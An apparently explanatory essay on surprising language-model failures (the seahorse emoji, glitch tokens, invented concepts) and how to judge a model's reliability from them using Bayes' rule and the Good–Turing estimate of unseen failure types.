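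*Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes Brian Huang's explanation of the failure. To write an emoji, a model has to bring its internal state h close to the output embedding of the right token. For a seahorse, it builds a state that combines "seahorse" with "emoji", much as it would for a fish. Since no seahorse emoji token exists, the model writes the closest match, such as a horse. The horse then becomes part of its input, and the model outputs a correction and tries again, but h still represents an emoji that has no token.

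This is the reverse of a glitch token, because the model has a meaning but no vocabulary entry to express it.

Huang's explanation accounts for the wrong symbols better than for models' false belief that a seahorse emoji exists. *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes two suggestions from Theia Vogel, who investigated the problem. Many people also believe that the emoji exists, so models may have learned the belief from their writing. Or both people and models may infer it from the many other sea creatures in Unicode. Someone proposed a seahorse emoji, but it was rejected in 2018. One could test for the belief separately from the output problem by asking models whether the emoji exists and having them answer only yes or no. A model that said yes would have the false belief, whether or not it also had the output problem.

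The ideal reply is that there is no seahorse emoji. If a model has already written a horse emoji, the next best reply is that it can't produce a seahorse and may be wrong about whether one exists. Kimi K2 eventually came close to this.

Admitting confusion is a more general skill, and *PhantomBench* (2026) tests it by asking models about concepts that don't exist. Six openly available models wrongly treated the concept as real 16.2 percent of the time when asked whether it existed, and 33.4 percent of the time when asked what it meant. They evidently could recognise some invented terms but often failed to do so when the question assumed the term was real. The rates ranged from 7.3 percent for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3 percent for Gemma 3. However, a model could get a perfect score on the invented terms by replying "I'm not sure" to everything. The models that declined most often also tended to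 decline questions about real concepts, so part of their good performance was general caution.

### People have blind spots too

Human errors can look just as strange as a model's. People misread optical illusions, let a suggested number sway their estimates, and remember an emoji that never existed. No employee is free of blind spots, so it is fairer to ask whether a model's blind spots are shared, known and allowed for than to demand that it have none.

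Nearly everyone shares many of the same blind spots, but these are well known, and people have developed habits to work around them. Pilots learn to trust their instruments in cloud because their sense of balance misleads them there. Editors ask someone else to proofread because writers overlook their own mistakes. These habits took a long time to develop, and they work because human weaknesses change little between generations, whereas a model's weaknesses may change with the next version.

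Every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, so asking a second copy is a poor check. A different model may not be a much better one. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, models from different families gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions, possibly because their training data overlapped. Two checkers that each miss 5 percent of errors will both miss only one error in 400 if their misses are independent, but one in 20 if they miss the same errors.

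### How far one failure should lower confidence

Glitch tokens are a good test of how much one failure reveals about the rest of a model, because researchers understand them well. A sceptic can point out that they come from a mismatch between the vocabulary and the training text, that suspicious embeddings show where to look for them, and that repairs fix most of them. On this view, a model's failure on " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a fault in how it handles one input, and is little or no evidence about the quality of its medical advice.

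Bayes' rule makes the argument more precise. Suppose a model is either sound, with only a few isolated faults, or brittle, with many unrelated failures that nobody has found. After someone discovers a failure,

new odds of brittle = old odds · P(failure | brittle) / P(failure | sound)

If every model with that vocabulary and training text would have the same bad tokens, the two probabilities are equal and the odds stay the same. The sceptic is right about this if the cause is independent of everything else in the model.

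Those who worry reply that the failure is evidence about how well the model was tested. OpenAI released a series of models with the same vocabulary, and outsiders working on something else found the bad tokens in 2023. Testing all 50,257 entries would not have been difficult. If, for example, thorough testing misses such a fault 20 percent of the time and careless testing misses it 80 percent of the time, finding the fault after release makes the odds of careless testing four times as high. Careless testing would also have missed other faults, so on this argument the failure is a reason to trust the whole model less, even if the tokens are harmless.

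Someone exploring GPT-2's embeddings partly foresaw the problem. They had noticed a group of odd tokens and guessed that these were common in the text used to build the vocabulary but missing from the training text. That guess did not predict that a chatbot would read one of them as "distribute". Explaining a failure afterwards restores less confidence than a warning would have, because the explanation doesn't show that anyone could have anticipated the next surprise.

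Those who worry also argue that surprising failures keep arising from different causes. Long repetition creates false attention sinks, silence makes Whisper write farewells, and a message with nothing attached made Claude Opus 5 write the user's part. Cleaning up the models' vocabularies would not fix these failures or the seahorse one. If the causes have nothing in common, fixing one gives no reason to expect fewer failures from the others.

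But a list of surprising failures is a biased sample. Millions of people use these models, some of them look for odd behaviour, and people rarely post about a model that ignored an irrelevant fact about cats. Even a model with very few faults would eventually produce a long list. The list shows that failures can have many causes, but not how often an ordinary user will encounter a new failure.

### What each side should expect from newer models

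Sceptics should expect bad tokens to become rarer and milder as developers match vocabularies to training text, and they should expect most failures in new models to be of known kinds. There is some evidence for this. Fan and colleagues found fewer than half as many glitch tokens in a later version of Mistral 7B as in an earlier one, and GPT-5's mistake with an Abkhaz word was much milder than the "distribute" error.

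Worriers can accept all of that. They should expect known kinds of failure to fade while new ones appear at much the same rate, especially where developers add something new, such as images, tools or longer tasks. Claude Opus 5's invented messages fit this prediction because they appeared in a 2026 model in response to ordinary words.

Counting glitch tokens in the next model therefore won't settle the dispute. Both sides expect a low count, and a high count might only mean that the developers didn't clean the vocabulary. The two sides disagree about what share of future failures will be of kinds nobody has seen before.

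### Estimating the share of unseen kinds

Statisticians have a simple way to estimate that share, named after the wartime codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Take a random sample of N failures, sort them into types, and let n₁ be the number of types that occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of an unseen type is

n₁ / N

Suppose a developer collects 50 failures and sorts them as follows.

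| Types | Failures of each type | Total failures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 30 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 12 | 1 | 12 |

The estimate is 12/50, so about 24 percent of further failures will be of types that are not in the table. If one of the 50 failures is removed at random, there is a 24 percent chance that it is one of the 12 whose type occurs only once, in which case its type is missing from the other 49. The next failure has about the same chance of being a type missing from the 50 already found.

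With only 50 failures, the estimate is rough. A standard approximation puts its typical error at about 8 percentage points here, so anything from 8 to 40 percent is plausible. The estimate also doesn't show how serious the unseen failures are, or whether they belong to one fairly common type or to thousands of rare ones. It is a share of failures, not of requests, so if one request in 1,000 fails, a failure of an unseen type should occur about once in 4,200 requests. This figure applies only to ordinary use, as do the upper bounds from clean tests.

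The method needs a random sample because it assumes that the failures already collected and those still to come have the same source. Adversarial testing breaks this assumption and can make the estimate too low or too high. Suppose a tester notices that one of the common types comes from glitch tokens and finds 500 more failures of that type. The estimate falls from 24 percent to 12/550, or about 2 percent, although the model hasn't changed. If the tester instead reports only new types of failure, every type occurs once and the estimate is 100 percent. Public collections of odd behaviour have the same problem, because people tend to post what others haven't seen.

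The result also depends on how someone sorts the failures into types. If six of the 12 single failures involve different bad tokens, a sceptic might count those six as one type. That leaves six types that occur once and halves the estimate to 12 percent. Someone who treats every token as a separate type gets a higher figure. The two sides would have to agree on the sorting before they saw the data, or each could choose the types that favoured its view.

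If they did agree, they could apply the same method to successive versions of a model. A falling share of unseen types would support the sceptics, and a steady share would support the worriers. But if one request in 1,000 fails, collecting 50 failures means checking about 50,000 random conversations, and the checkers would have to recognise wrong answers that look right.
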